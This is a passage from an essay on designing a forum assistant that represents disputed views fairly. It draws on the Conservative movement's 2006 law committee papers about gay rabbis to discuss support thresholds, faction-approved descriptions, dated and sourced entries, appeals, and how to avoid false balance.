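But whether a view meets a threshold depends on whose support counts. Five of the committee's 25 voting terms ended each year, and the movement's leading organisations chose the replacements, subject to the executive council's approval. On a forum, the same dispute would be about who counts as a member. The seven-vote papers show that people who control exceptions to a threshold can control the result.

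A less obvious problem is that whether a view gets listed can depend on how positions are divided. Suppose an assistant for the climbing forum lists any view that at least 5 percent of members hold. Eight percent want to ban all discussion of soloing, half because of the danger to beginners and half because they are tired of the arguments. Their view is listed if it counts as one position but left out if it counts as two with 4 percent each, and choosing a threshold doesn't settle which way of counting is correct.

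### Descriptions that each faction approves

Letting people describe their own position protects them from caricature. In 2006, for example, JTA and the Jewish Journal both wrote that Levy's paper called for reparative therapy, which aims to change people's sexual orientation. In a clarification attached to the paper, Levy (2019) wrote that nothing in it should be read as "endorsing or recommending" such therapy, and that he had recognised the therapy's possible harm when he wrote the paper. In a resolution, the Rabbinical Assembly (2020) condemned the therapy and stated that no member of the committee had an opinion in favour of it.

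An assistant that repeated the newspapers' description would attribute to Levy a position he rejects, but using only his clarification would omit how reporters, and apparently some colleagues, understood the paper at the time. Dorff, who voted against the paper, told the Jewish Journal that Levy had found one person who said orientation could change, despite overwhelming research to the contrary. The fairest entry would quote the paper, give Levy's clarification with its date, and mention the dispute.

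Each faction should therefore have the main say over its own description but no veto over its rivals' descriptions, or the most hostile faction could block the list. A developer might also look for neutral wording by scoring alternatives for group-informed consensus, Polis's measure of support across groups. Factions also have internal minorities, so whoever approves a description may not speak for everyone it covers. For instance, of the permissive paper's 13 supporters, eight voted against Levy's paper, four abstained on it, and one, Aaron Mackler, supported both. No single description of "the liberal side" would have fitted them all.

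### Dates, named sources and a right of appeal

The committee's records are a good model. Each paper carries its date, the vote and the names of those who voted each way. *You have wrestled with God and human and prevailed* (Frydman-Kohl, 2007), a dissent from the permissive papers, has a note at the top saying that dissents are not official positions. Levy's clarification has a note below it saying that authors' updates are usually their own views, without a committee vote.

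Dates matter because a list of positions can become outdated. Roth predicted that his side would lose out within two years. The Rabbinical Assembly's 2020 resolution cited the permissive paper but not Roth's. An assistant that described the two 2006 opinions as the movement's current balance would probably mislead people.

For an assistant, each entry could list the position, who holds it, the source, the date and who approved the wording. Members could challenge an entry, and someone other than its author would decide the challenge and publish the reasons. Conservative Judaism has had a similar process. In 1992, its law committee reaffirmed its refusal to admit openly gay students to rabbinical school. Two leaders asked the committee to reconsider in 2003, and it reached a different result three years later. A developer could correct an assistant's entry much faster, in an afternoon.

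Whoever hears appeals also has power, so the dispute can move up yet another level. I don't think any procedure avoids this.

But members can contest a signed entry, unlike a hidden setting in a developer's software. The losing side at least knows who made the decision, what evidence they used, and how to ask for it to be reconsidered.

### When the assistant has to act

An assistant can answer a question by listing the positions, but some tasks need a decision. If the climbing forum's assistant also moderates posts, it has to leave a photograph of soloing up or take it down, even if it explains both sides to the person who posted it. Either choice favours one faction, even if it lasts only while members argue. A warning label is a compromise, but someone still has to decide to use it.

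The Conservative movement dealt with this by leaving the decision to its seminaries. The committee could approve two contradictory papers only because each seminary decided for itself whether to admit an applicant. A forum with one front page can't divide a decision that way, so it needs a separate rule for deciding what to do, such as a vote or a moderator's ruling. The assistant can apply the rule while telling members that many of them disagree with it, who made it and how to appeal.

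### When balance misleads

Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn range can produce false balance, in which a weakly supported view looks as credible as a strong one. A low threshold makes this more likely. Levy's paper had fewer than half as many votes as either of the other two, and more opponents than supporters, but someone who read in 2006 that the committee had approved three papers could easily have thought they had equal support.

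Tucker argued that nobody should rank approved opinions by their votes. That makes sense for rabbis, who can read the papers and judge the arguments. A member who gets a three-line summary from an assistant has much less information, and leaving out the vote counts would hide the important fact of how much support each opinion has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer, although they note that the models of the time did this poorly.

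Factual claims should be judged by evidence, not by how many people support them. For example, the Rabbinical Assembly's resolution cites multiple studies finding that therapy to change someone's sexual orientation doesn't work and causes harm. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish answers that people can conclusively verify from those that are merely reasonable. An assistant should state such research findings directly and list competing positions only on questions the evidence can't settle, such as what Jewish law requires of a gay man who wants to be a rabbi.

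The distinction would help the newcomer on the climbing forum too. If three members in a hundred think that every climber should aspire to solo, an assistant that gave their view a third of its answer would badly misrepresent the forum. The assistant could first tell the newcomer that a fall without a rope is likely to kill him, then explain that members disagree about whether experienced climbers should take that risk. The developer might leave the three members' view out of answers to beginners, provided that it notes the omission in the public record and the three can appeal.
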